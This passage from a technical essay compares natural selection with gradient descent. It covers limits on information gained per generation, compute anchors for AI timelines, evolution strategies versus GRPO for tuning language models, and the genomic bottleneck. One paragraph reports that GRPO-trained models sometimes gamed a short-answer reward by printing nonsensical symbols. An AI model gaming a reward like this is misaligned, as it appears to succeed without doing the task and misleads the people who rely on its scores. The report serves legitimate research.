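For a genome the size of ours, √*G* is about 10,000. Worden, who supplies that figure, rejects the result on two grounds. One is that MacKay never defined a meaningful quantity of information, since no observer can look at a genome and tell the good bits from the bad. This objection has some merit, because after one generation of the example above, each bit's chance of being good has risen only from 50 to 50.4 per cent, and calling that a gain of 40 bits is generous. But the definition doesn't explain the whole disagreement. After a few hundred generations of the same process, nearly all 10,000 bits are good, while Worden's formula would have allowed a gain of only a few hundred bits.

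His other objection is that fitness does not add up the way MacKay assumed. A protein's shape is not a sum of contributions from separate bits of DNA. A chain of chemical reactions needs every one of its enzymes, so fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. He adds that bad variants must vastly outnumber good ones, and that many generations pass before a good one appears for selection to act on.

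MacKay objected in return that Worden's model gives each genotype a fixed chance of having children, whereas in MacKay's model animals compete, and an animal's survival depends on who else is in the population. Worden calls this a red herring.

#### A more general limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, help to settle the argument because they start from a definition that covers both sides. They imagine running the same stretch of evolution many times, with selection and without it. Without selection, chance alone determines which variants take over. The information that selection has stored is the difference between the two sets of outcomes:

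$$D = \sum_u \psi(u)\,\log_2\frac{\psi(u)}{\varphi(u)}$$

Here ψ(*u*) is the probability of outcome *u* with selection, and φ(*u*) is its probability without. They prove that the information stored about the state of the population grows in one generation by at most

$$k\,N\,C$$

where *N* is the population size, *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents, and *C* measures how unequal the animals' expected numbers of offspring are. The limits that Kimura and Worden proposed amount to *C* alone, so the general limit is higher by a factor of about *N*.

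The extra factor comes from chance. Kimura and Worden analysed selection as if its outcome were certain. To guarantee that a variant takes over in one generation, selection would have to stop every animal without it from breeding, which yields only one bit per unit of *C*. Slightly raising the odds of many variants at once yields many more bits per unit of *C*. With *N* = 10,000, *k* = 2 and *C* = 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation, which would fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this happened, because some selection was probably strong, and so yielded fewer bits per unit of *C*, and changes in the environment could have reversed earlier gains.

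They also ran a simulation that bears on Worden's point about products. Each of 1,000 genes had a good version that multiplied fitness by 1.01, and the population reproduced sexually. Selection kept the genes 88 bits away from what chance would produce, with very little inequality in breeding. The simulation tested how much information a population can maintain rather than how fast it gains it, but it shows that weak selection can still work when fitness effects multiply. Worden's objection is strongest for parts that are useless until they fit together, and weaker for traits such as height, which many genes each affect slightly. Genetic surveys have found that such traits are common.

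So one bit per generation is not a general law for animals that reproduce sexually. Nobody has measured the actual rate for a whole species, and it may still be about one bit or less. Anyone whose argument depends on evolution being thousands of times less informative per step than gradient descent should state which limit they are using.

### Yudkowsky's bound on the size of a genome

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) made the one-bit limit familiar to people interested in AI. Yudkowsky took the limit to hold for mammals and used it to derive a limit on the total information a genome can store. Copying errors continually damage DNA. A severe error kills its first carrier, while a mild one may spread to thousands of people before it causes a death, but on average it takes one death to remove each harmful error. With one error per 10<sup>8</sup> letters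 of DNA and one bit of selection in each generation, he concluded that selection can protect about 10<sup>8</sup> letters, or 25 megabytes at two bits per letter.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check his calculation, and it did not give the expected result. Wei Dai, another forum member, rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information a genome could support rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which would leave room for all of our DNA to be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a note asking readers not to cite his calculation. The LessWrong Wiki later suggested that Worden might have imposed extra conditions, or that his paper might be wrong.

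Wei Dai's result looks less strange now than it did in 2007, because in 2008 Chris Watkins derived a limit of the same inverse-square form for large populations under weak selection. Yudkowsky's figure is closer to what theory predicts when selection is strong or when organisms reproduce asexually.

In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that Yudkowsky had mixed up two kinds of information. If a program grows mostly by random changes and its author chooses only *K* bits, far more than *K* bits of the finished program might still do something useful, because the chosen bits came to depend on the random ones. Yudkowsky accepted that the speed limit does not restrict how many letters of DNA can change, but maintained that selection has to protect every letter that matters.

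*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) gives an extreme example of what Aaronson had in mind. In its model, every site in a genome affects the usefulness of every other site. Starting from a random genome of 5 million sites, evolution makes only about 17 improvements before any further single change would do harm, so selection then protects every site. A biologist who counted protected sites would credit selection with 10 million bits, although almost the whole sequence is as random as when it started. Real genes interact less than those in the model, but the number of sites that selection protects, at least 7 per cent of the human genome, is still not a reliable measure of how much evolution has learned.

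### What a network can take from text

We can calculate an upper limit on the information in one update of the pretraining example from either its data or the network's weights. If there are 128,000 possible tokens, identifying one takes 17 bits, so a batch of 15 million tokens contains at most about 255 million bits. The network also has to store what it learns in its weights. Seventy billion weights of 16 bits each can hold about 1.1 trillion bits, which averages 1.1 million bits for each of the million updates.

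The true figure must be much lower, because a lot of text is unpredictable detail not worth keeping, and many different settings of the weights produce nearly the same behaviour. If the network kept only a thousandth of what its weights could hold, it would gain about 1,100 bits per update. That is still a thousand times the one-bit limit that Kimura and Worden proposed, but only about twice the 600 bits in the example from Hledík and colleagues, and well below MacKay's 10,000. If the one-bit limit is right, we can be very confident that gradient descent gains more per update than evolution does per generation. If it is wrong, we need a better estimate of what networks retain before we can make that claim.

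Bits also differ in what they do. One bit in a genome might change how quickly an animal forms associations, and so affect everything the animal learns, while one bit in a network's weights might help to record the date of a battle. Counting bits measures how much information each process has stored, but not how useful that information is.

### Computation

In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it might take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Two of her six reference points, which she called anchors, correspond to the two natural learning processes.

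Her lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain does while growing up. Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that roughly 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second would be enough to match a brain. A person reaches age 32 after about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so the total is about 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Cotra's evolution anchor is the computation done by all the nervous systems that lived between the first animals with neurons and modern humans. Most of those animals were tiny. She assumed that roughly 10<sup>21</sup> of them were alive at any time and that each performed about 10<sup>4</sup> operations per second, as a nematode worm might. Over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, a few hundred million years, this comes to 10<sup>41</sup> operations.

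A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight per token, so the pretraining example would use about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or six human lifetimes' worth. Evolution used 10<sup>41</sup> operations, more than 10<sup>16</sup> times as many. Almost none of them went on selection, since nobody has to calculate which worm leaves more offspring. The worms' nervous systems performed these operations while the worms were alive, so the figure measures the computation used to test the candidates.

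In 2020, Cotra already thought the lifetime anchor was unlikely to be right, and it proved too low as a forecast for the methods of the time. The most expensive training runs reached about 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the end of 2021, and later ones went well beyond it, but the transformation did not arrive when they passed that mark. No training run has come close to the evolution anchor, to which Cotra gave a weight of 10 per cent.

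Many people instead treat the evolution anchor as an upper bound. They argue that if a blind search found human intelligence with 10<sup>41</sup> operations, engineers who know what they are looking for should not need more. But the figure leaves out the bodies, weather and predators that tested each nervous system, which engineers repeating the search would also have to simulate. There is also a selection effect, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have analysed. Only a planet where evolution succeeded has anyone on it to do the calculation, so our existence does not show that 10<sup>41</sup> operations are usually enough. They point out that complex learning and memory evolved separately in several groups of animals. This is better evidence, because we would be here even if they had evolved only in our own line.

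Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in 2021, arguing that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other will need. That seems too strong for the upper bound, which requires only that engineers could imitate evolution if everything else failed. The objection works better against the lifetime anchor. Evolution's 10<sup>41</sup>-operation search produced the drives and learning rules that a child's brain starts with, so the 10<sup>24</sup> operations cover only the learning done during childhood by a brain that evolution has already designed. A network that starts from random weights gets only as much of that head start as its engineers manage to build in.

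## Comparing what a single update responds to

The mathematical case for likening natural selection to gradient descent is that small random mutations followed by selection move a genome, on average, in the direction that most increases fitness. If error counts as negative fitness, gradient descent seems to take the same kind of step. The derivation is short, but it leaves out a good deal of biology.

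### A derivation from mutation and selection

Suppose that a genome is a list of numbers, *x*, instead of a string of DNA letters. A cell divides into an exact copy of itself and a mutant with the genome *x* + ε, where the mutation ε is as likely to point in one direction as in any other. One of the two survives to divide again. Fitness *f* here is a score that decides such contests, and the mutant's chance of winning rises with its advantage. For very small mutations, that chance is

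$$\tfrac{1}{2} + k\,\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

where ∇*f* is the gradient of fitness, ε · ∇*f* is the mutant's advantage, and *k* measures how strongly selection responds to an advantage. To get the average change in the genome, we multiply each possible mutation by its chance of surviving and add up the results. The ½ contributes nothing, because every mutation has an equally likely opposite. What remains is

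$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta x] = k\,\sigma^2\,\nabla f(x)$$

where σ² is the variance of the mutation in each number.

For example, suppose the genome consists of two numbers, body size and fur length, and every mutation raises or lowers each by 0.1. Fitness rises by 0.3 per unit of size and 0.1 per unit of fur, and *k* is 1. A larger mutant with longer fur has a fitness advantage of 0.04, so it survives 54 per cent of the time. A larger mutant with shorter fur survives 52 per cent of the time, a smaller one with longer fur 48 per cent, and a smaller one with shorter fur 46 per cent. Averaged over all four mutations, size grows by 0.003 and fur by 0.001, the same three-to-one ratio as the slopes. Single steps are much noisier. The genome stays the same half the time, and 47 per cent of the changes lower fitness.

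Nothing in nature fully meets the assumptions behind this result.

| Assumption | What happens in nature | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness depends only on the genome | It also depends on the surroundings and on rivals, and both change | The slope shifts as the population climbs, much as it does for an agent that trains against copies of itself |
| The genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers, and mutations favour no direction | DNA consists of letters, its length varies, and some mutations are commoner than others | The average step leans towards the common mutations |
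| Mutations are tiny | Some mutations have large effects | Selection compares two distant points, which gives only a rough estimate of the slope |
| One mutation competes at a time | Many variants spread at once | Good mutations in separate lineages compete with each other |
| Parents do not mix their genes | Many species reproduce sexually | The model needs a different treatment of inheritance |

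The average change stays closer to the gradient when both of the last two assumptions fail than when only the first of them does. If many small mutations are spreading at once and sex keeps shuffling them into new combinations, each one eventually takes over or dies out according to its own effect on fitness, and the average change again follows the gradient. This holds only if the whole population keeps interbreeding, so it does not cover the formation of new species. It also requires that a variant's fitness not depend on how common the variant is. Sex ratios violate this condition because a tendency to produce sons is an advantage when males are rare and a disadvantage when they are common, so neither that tendency nor the tendency to produce daughters takes over.

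### Is this an equivalence?

Critics of the derivation accept that the average step points uphill, but they object to calling the two processes equivalent, partly because the randomness is different. In gradient descent, it comes from the choice of training examples. Every example about money might push two weights up, and every example about rivers might push them both down, with the pushes cancelling out over the whole dataset. A batch with more examples about money than about rivers would then raise both weights together. Random mutations would move the two weights independently, because neither affects the average error.

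Another reason is that an engineer sets the learning rate, which scales the step in gradient descent, whereas the size of the step in selection depends on how the chance of survival varies with fitness.

The critics also argue that the result was inevitable. If mutations favour no direction and are too small for curvature to matter, only the slope can give the average step a direction. Almost any local search method would pass the same test, including methods that engineers consider clearly different from each other.

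Defenders reply that a more realistic model would have the right kind of randomness. If some contests took place in dry years and others in wet ones, traits that help in dry years would become more or less common together. They add that engineers often use variants of gradient descent, and that the conclusions people draw from evolution rarely depend on which variant they use. One such variant is Adam, which rescales each weight's steps according to its past gradients. Critics answer that engineers keep inventing variants because the differences matter. Adam, for instance, is often much faster than plain gradient descent.

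Whether a detail matters therefore depends on the conclusion being drawn. The derivation shows that selection can improve a design without foresight by following local slopes. It cannot support a claim about how quickly or reliably selection does this, because it omits the details that determine speed and reliability.

A more exact result is available for neural networks. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a procedure that adds a small random number to every weight of a network and then decides whether to keep the mutant. One version always keeps a mutant with a lower error *U*, and keeps a mutant with a higher error with probability *e*<sup>−βΔ*U*</sup>, so that a larger β means stricter selection. In the limit of small mutations, the weights follow

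$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla U(x) + \text{noise}$$

This is gradient descent with a constant learning rate of βσ²/2, plus noise. If selection instead rejects every mutation that raises the error, the average step is about 0.4σ long whether the slope is steep or gentle, and only its direction depends on the gradient. The critics are right that the step size depends on how selection works, but under at least one natural rule the average step is proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent.

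Whitelam and colleagues tested the stricter version on a network with 90 weights that had to reproduce a sine wave. They ran the evolutionary process 1,000 times from the same starting weights. Individual runs strayed from the path of gradient descent, but their average stayed close to it, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. With larger mutations, the average moved away from that path, although the network could still learn until the mutations became very large.

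The averaging matters a great deal. Each run tried ten million mutations to get as far as gradient descent did in a million steps. By the paper's formulas, the random part of a single step is about 17 times as long as the downhill part in a network of 90 weights. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of weights, so it would be about 470,000 for the network of 70 billion weights in the earlier pretraining example.

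### Selection on a whole population

A stronger argument for likeness follows the average traits of a population instead of the fate of one mutant. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, starts from the Price equation, under which selection changes the average of a trait by the covariance between that trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. If offspring resemble their parents on average, and fitness is close to a straight line across the existing range of variation, this becomes the Lande equation:

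$$\Delta \bar{x} = C\,\nabla \ln W$$

Here *W* is fitness and *C* is a table of the traits' variances and covariances. Suppose that body length and tail length in a population of mice each have a heritable variance of 4 mm², with a covariance of 3 mm². Each extra millimetre of body length raises fitness by 1 per cent, and tail length has no effect. Average body length then increases by 0.04 mm per generation and average tail length by 0.03 mm. Selection still increases fitness, but the existing variation affects the direction of change, and a trait that does not vary cannot respond.

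This model allows for many variants at once. It also shows that selection can change traits together, as batches of text change weights together, although inheritance links the traits, while the weights are linked by the examples that use them. Vanchurin goes further and treats *C* as describing the geometry of the space the population climbs through, which makes the Lande equation gradient ascent in that space. This requires an extra assumption about how genotypes are distributed. He compares the result with optimizers such as Adam, but which optimizer evolution most resembles depends on the pattern of noise in evolutionary change, which nobody has measured.

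### One score for a whole life

In each of these models, fitness is a single number for a whole life, and this is the biggest difference between selection and ordinary training. A reader of the exchange between Alexander and Yudkowsky compared selection to changing the blueprint of a house, and gradient descent to being in the house during the day, directing repairs. An agent in training that walks towards some cheese and gets a reward becomes more likely to walk towards cheese in similar situations. For selection to produce the same change, a mutation has to make animals more inclined to approach cheese, and its carriers have to live out their lives with all its other effects.

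An example in Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, helps to show how much this costs. It concerns a combination lock with 23 wheels, each of which can show any of 26 letters. Arthur uses the lock to argue that selection can accumulate improvements in a single object, with no population and no reproduction. But the time it takes depends heavily on the feedback:

- If the lock reveals only whether the whole combination is right, random guessing at one guess per second takes about 10<sup>25</sup> years.
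- If every wheel stops as soon as it shows the right letter, while the others keep spinning, Arthur's formula gives about 97 guesses.
- Suppose that the lock reveals only how many letters are right. Someone who turns one randomly chosen wheel at a time, and undoes any turn that lowers the count, needs about 2,200 guesses.

The last case is an addition to Arthur's example and is the closest to selection on fitness. It takes about 23 times as long as when each wheel gives its own signal, and the ratio is generally about the number of wheels. A sexually reproducing population would do better than one person turning one wheel at a time because it tests many changes at once, as MacKay showed with his model. But selection would still act on the combined effect of those changes rather than on each one separately.

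Training on text is much more like the lock in which every wheel gives a signal. Each token in a batch has its own error, which backpropagation traces to particular weights, so a mistake about French verbs can change the weights responsible for French verbs regardless of how the network did on everything else.

### Effects too small for selection to notice

Luck adds to the difficulty. Biologists call the random change in gene frequencies that it causes genetic drift. In a population of *N* breeding animals with two copies of each gene, a new variant that has no effect on fitness has a chance of 1/(2*N*) of eventually taking over. According to a standard formula in population genetics, a variant whose copies each add *s* to fitness has that chance multiplied by

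$$\frac{4Ns}{1-e^{-4Ns}}$$

Strictly, *N* is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. It is often much smaller than the actual number of individuals. By a common rule of thumb, selection cannot reliably act on effects smaller than about 1/(2*N*), which is 0.00005 for an effective population of 10,000.

In a hypothetical population, one mouse in 10,000 meets a certain snake before breeding. A variant makes mice leap sideways when they see the snake, which raises their chance of surviving the encounter by 5 percentage points. Averaged over all mice, the variant raises the chance of survival by 0.000005, a tenth of the threshold. By the formula, it is only 10 per cent more likely to spread through the whole population than a variant that has no effect. A variant that makes mice leap the wrong way, and lowers their survival by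 the same amount, is only 10 per cent less likely to spread. The population will therefore accumulate helpful and harmful responses to the snake at nearly the same rate.

In a single generation, chance outweighs selection by even more. When half the gene copies in the population are the helpful version, selection raises their share by about 0.0001 percentage points per generation, while drift typically moves it by about 0.35 percentage points, up or down.

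The threshold is gradual. A variant exactly at the threshold, 0.00005, is already 2.3 times as likely to take over as a neutral one. The threshold is also lower in larger populations. With a million breeding mice, the sideways leap would be 20 times as likely to take over as a neutral variant. So we can safely call a response invisible to selection only if we know both its value and the population size.

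Gradient descent has no such threshold. In the earlier rent example, a single flat was enough to change the weight. If a training set contains one example of a rare situation, the network's response to that situation can change as soon as it trains on the example.

Selection can still prepare animals for rare dangers if one variant helps with many of them. If handling each of a thousand dangers gives an advantage of 0.000005, a variant that helps with all of them has a total advantage of 0.005, a hundred times the threshold. A variant that makes mice warier of anything unfamiliar, or quicker to learn from a narrow escape, could therefore spread easily, even though a special response to one snake could not.

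### Batches and rewards for outcomes

Real training is less responsive than the example with one flat suggests. In the earlier pretraining example, each token contributes only one fifteen-millionth of a step. If the other tokens push the same weights in the opposite direction, a rare example will have almost no effect.

But the order of the calculation still matters, because gradient descent works out a correction for each token before averaging the corrections, whereas selection acts only on a total. If a weight matters for just one rare phrase, the other tokens in the batch don't contribute to its correction, so the correction may be small but isn't obscured.

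Reinforcement learning can remove much of this advantage. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for language models, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward, often 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then makes every token in the better answers more likely and every token in the worse ones less likely. If the model reasons well for a page and makes a mistake in the last line, the program penalizes the good reasoning as much as the mistake. Something similar happens in evolution when a mouse responds perfectly to a hawk and then dies in a cold winter.

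GRPO keeps two advantages over selection. It scores a single answer rather than an organism's whole life, and backpropagation still identifies how changing each weight would make the tokens in that answer more or less likely. A method that tries random changes to the weights and uses only the resulting scores lacks the second advantage.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies are a family of such methods. A simple version starts each round with one model, makes *N* copies, and adds different random noise to all the weights of each copy. It scores every copy on the task and then updates the original:

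$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where θ stands for the weights, α is the learning rate, ε<sub>*i*</sub> is the noise in copy *i*, and *Z*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of standard deviations by which that copy's score beats the average. Copies that did well pull the model towards them, and copies that did badly push it away.

The rent predictor with one weight needs only two copies. If its weight of 3 becomes 3.1 in one copy and 2.9 in the other, their squared errors on the two-room flat are 14.44 and 17.64. Subtracting the second error from the first and dividing by 0.2, the difference between the weights, gives −16, which is exactly the gradient found with calculus.

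Each copy's score reflects changes to all the weights at once, so the program has to separate their effects by averaging. If the score changes linearly with the weights, the random error in the estimated gradient is about √(*d*/*N*) times as long as the gradient, where *d* is the number of weights and *N* is the number of copies. For a model with 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the error is about 15,000 times as long as the gradient.

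In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove that the average update approaches the true gradient as networks grow, if the noise added to each weight shrinks faster than 1/√*d*. This is further evidence that the two processes are alike, but it concerns the average over infinitely many copies. A single update made with 30 copies still has an error, which looks too large for the method to work for language models. Until recently, according to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), researchers assumed that evolution strategies needed populations in the thousands.

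### Language models tuned by random changes

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, nevertheless tuned every weight in models with up to 8 billion weights, using 30 copies of the model per round. Their main test was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Every method evaluated the same number of training questions. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, later ran the same task on a newer model, also with 30 copies.

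| Experiment | Model | Before tuning | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% after 100 rounds, 78.6% after 300 |

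The large lead that evolution strategies had in the first experiments nearly disappears in the last one. Both teams searched for good GRPO settings, so the difference may come from the choice of model or some detail of training that neither team isolated. On three other tasks (mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension), Hoy and colleagues found that evolution strategies beat GRPO by 1.5 to 5.2 points after 300 rounds. After 100 rounds, however, evolution strategies trailed in chemistry, at 68.1 per cent against 74.9. Overall, the two methods seem roughly equal, which is surprising given how much random error each evolution strategies update contains.

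Hoy and colleagues explain it by supposing that most directions in the space of weights hardly affect the reward. Along those directions, the updates add up to a random walk, which does little harm to the task, while along the few that matter the model makes steady progress. For the random part, they derive

$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\, d\, T}{N}$$

where *T* is the number of rounds. They trained a model of about 4 billion weights on the four tasks in turn, for 100 rounds each, with α = 0.00075. The formula predicts that the weights will have moved a distance of 87 after the first task, then 122, 150 and 173. The measured distances were 87, 123, 150 and 173. GRPO moved the weights by only 1.0 after the first task and 1.8 after the last. Nearly all the movement under evolution strategies was therefore random.

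This closely resembles genetic drift. In both cases, chance changes whatever the score does not measure, and the variance of those changes is inversely proportional to population size. These changes can also weaken the model's other abilities. After the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with evolution strategies but rose slightly to 78.3 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports weight changes about 1,000 times as large as GRPO's and a progressive loss of earlier skills, though it tracked only one such skill.

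Qiu and colleagues found the opposite on a task that rewarded short answers. Evolution strategies changed the model's behaviour less than GRPO did while earning a similar reward. Models trained with GRPO also sometimes got the reward by printing a few nonsensical symbols, unless the researchers penalised them for straying from the original model. This did not happen with evolution strategies in their runs. The researchers suggest that a single bad solution is harder to exploit when the method scores many slightly different models, most of which would not share the flaw, but they did not test this explanation directly. The result suggests that the narrower feedback of gradient-based training is not always safer.

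#### How many copies are enough

The population size needed depends on how informative the score is. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, start from two conflicting findings. One copy per round had been enough when the reward was based on the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, but tasks marked right or wrong often needed about 30. With right-or-wrong marks, two copies may get the same score, and the model then learns nothing from that round. The usual way of standardising scores causes another problem. It turns any difference between two copies into +1 and −1, so a lucky lead of one question has the same effect as a large lead. When Cho and Han removed the standardisation, two copies were enough to improve models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights on school mathematics and on classifying questions, though they do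 not claim that two will always be enough.

Pretraining needs larger populations. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from random weights with populations from 2 to 1,048,576, and populations of 2 did much worse than larger ones. They made such large populations practical with EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each table of weights from two short lists of numbers instead of drawing a separate number for every weight. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that in a simplified setting this shortcut adds only about 0.1 per cent to the variance for tables 4,096 weights wide.

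With the largest population, the small evolved model reached a test error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a network of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size. The comparison is loose because the two networks had different architectures. The evolved network also learned more from each batch by using far more computation, about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

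When Sarkar and colleagues tuned models that others had pretrained, the computing demands were more even. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 35 per cent with their method and 23 per cent with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. A model with 14 billion weights improved from 13 to 30 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 7 to 33 per cent on the 2025 AIME.

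The most likely reason for the gap between pretraining and tuning is that a pretrained model already contains most of what a new task requires, so only a few directions matter. A network that starts from random weights has to learn vocabulary, grammar and facts, and a single score for each copy conveys them slowly. An argument that treats training as selection is therefore stronger for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for pretraining.

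### Which solutions are cheap to find

Even if mutation and gradient descent climb the same slopes on average, different kinds of solution may be easy for each to reach. One argument for this is that a mutation can occur without anything having to calculate its effects. A mutation can change the shape of a protein, which alters how a brain develops, which alters what an animal does years later. This chain might involve ten million steps in sequence, but its length doesn't make the mutation any harder to produce. Selection acts against the chain only to the extent that it uses energy or otherwise reduces fitness. Calculating a gradient for the same mutation would mean tracing its effects through protein folding, brain growth and the behaviour of rivals, which no computer could do.

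Gradient descent in a language model works through a fixed and fairly small number of layers. According to this argument, it therefore tends to find many short procedures that run side by side, each suggested by patterns in the training data. A solution is simple for evolution if its instructions are short, but simple for a network if it fits into a few layers and the data lead towards it. If so, the fact that evolution produced brains that search and plan is poor evidence that training will produce a mesa-optimizer.

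The argument works best for a single pass through a network. When a model writes out its reasoning, each token is fed back into the next pass, so an 80-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens goes through 800,000 layers in sequence. Reinforcement learning then rewards the final answer. Such a model could carry out a long search in its written reasoning even if no single pass contains one.

The difference also probably doesn't come from using mutations rather than gradients. Hoy and colleagues compared the weights found by evolution strategies with those found by GRPO. The two methods changed the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, but blends of the two models in various proportions were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate. The methods had apparently found related solutions. Both started from the same pretrained model, so this result cannot show what random changes would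 find from scratch. But it suggests that whether a process changes weights or a genome matters more than how it chooses the change.

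## Working out what evolution can set: hyperparameters, rewards and instincts

A newborn animal gets no synapse strengths from its parents, so selection can shape its brain only through its genome. In his conversation with Alexander, Yudkowsky estimated how much information the human genome can hold about wiring the brain. The genome contains about 3 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. Each is one of four kinds and so takes two bits to record, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, in total. Yudkowsky supposed that 90 per cent of this is junk and that a tenth of the rest wires up neurons. That leaves 7.5 megabytes for a brain with about 100 trillion synapses.

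### Testing the 7.5-megabyte estimate

Researchers agree on the total size of the genome. Each person carries two copies, but they differ in only about one DNA letter per thousand, so the second copy adds little information.

A tenth is a reasonable guess at the share of the genome that does something, since selection protects at least 7 per cent of it. The share that wires neurons is much less certain, because many genes have several functions. Some of the proteins that guide growing nerve fibres also guide growing blood vessels, for instance, so there is no separate stretch of brain-wiring DNA to measure. Yudkowsky offered his figure only as a supposition, and it could easily be several times too high or too low.

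In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) calculates that identifying the neuron a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits in a brain of 100 billion neurons. Specifying all 100 trillion connections takes 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or about 460 terabytes. The main conclusion would hold even if these figures were far off.

| What counts as wiring instructions | Size | A full list of connections is larger by a factor of |
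|---|---|---|
| The whole genome | 750 MB | 600,000 |
| The tenth that does something | 75 MB | 6 million |
| Yudkowsky's tenth of that tenth | 7.5 MB | 60 million |

The list could be shorter because most connections are local. If each neuron could reach only 10,000 others, about 13 bits per synapse would be enough. That would shorten the list by about two thirds, but the human genome would still be far too small to hold it.

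### The genomic bottleneck

Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. It doesn't affect every animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a complete table of which ones connect takes about 91,000 bits. Its genome holds 200 million bits, enough for about two thousand such tables, and the wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next.

A mammal's genome has to contain rules for wiring the brain instead of a list of every connection. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is a very short rule that can wire a grid of any size. Other rules connect a nerve fibre to cells with a certain molecule on their surface, and others repeat one small circuit many times. The parts of the cortex that handle sight and hearing have quite similar wiring, which suggests that much of the cortex repeats a common design.

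Zador suspects that the bottleneck is useful. A short set of rules cannot record accidental details of the past, so it may generalise better to new conditions. He points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so evolution could have given us a bigger one. This is weak support, since most of a lungfish's extra DNA consists of repeated sequences that probably do little. Instructions that matter are hard to maintain, because selection has to keep removing the copying errors in them.

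### Compressing a trained network

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a short set of rules can produce a skill that works from the start. Their p-network (for phenotype) does the task, and a much smaller g-network (for genome) generates the p-network's weights. Every neuron in the p-network has a label made of ones and zeros, which represent molecules on its surface. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

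In each training cycle, the p-network first trains on the task for several steps. The g-network then learns to reproduce the resulting weights, but only roughly, because it is too small to memorise them. This rough version replaces the p-network's weights, and the next cycle begins. The process gradually finds weights that do the task well and follow a pattern simple enough for the g-network to store.

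| Task | Weights in the p-network | Compression | Accuracy before any practice | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights gets about 10 per cent on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy also fell to 10 per cent, so the skill depended on which neurons were connected, not just on the mix of strong and weak connections.

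The compressed networks started well but did not learn any faster. On the photographs, they followed the same learning curve as an ordinary network, starting further along it. A genome evolved for digits was a slightly worse start than random weights for recognising clothes. But when the researchers used the first two layers of the photograph network to start a network that reads house numbers, layers that had passed through the bottleneck worked better than layers copied directly. Starting with the last two layers made learning slower than starting with random weights. Early layers of an image network usually respond to edges and textures, which are useful for almost any picture, whereas late layers are specific to the original categories.

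These results fall far short of the compression a brain needs, which is at least 600,000-fold on the figures above. The g-network also has an advantage over any genome, because it learns directly from the weights that practice produced. Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks with gradient descent, which they did not intend as a model of evolution. So they showed that a skill can fit through a narrow bottleneck, but not that selection would find the instructions for it.

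### What the megabytes contain

Byrnes and Zador agree on the arithmetic but draw opposite conclusions from it. Byrnes concludes that people must learn nearly everything they know. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, because animals do so much before they have had time to learn it. A colt walks within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows with tunnels of different lengths and layouts, and a mouse reared by a foster mother of another species still digs the kind of burrow its own species digs.

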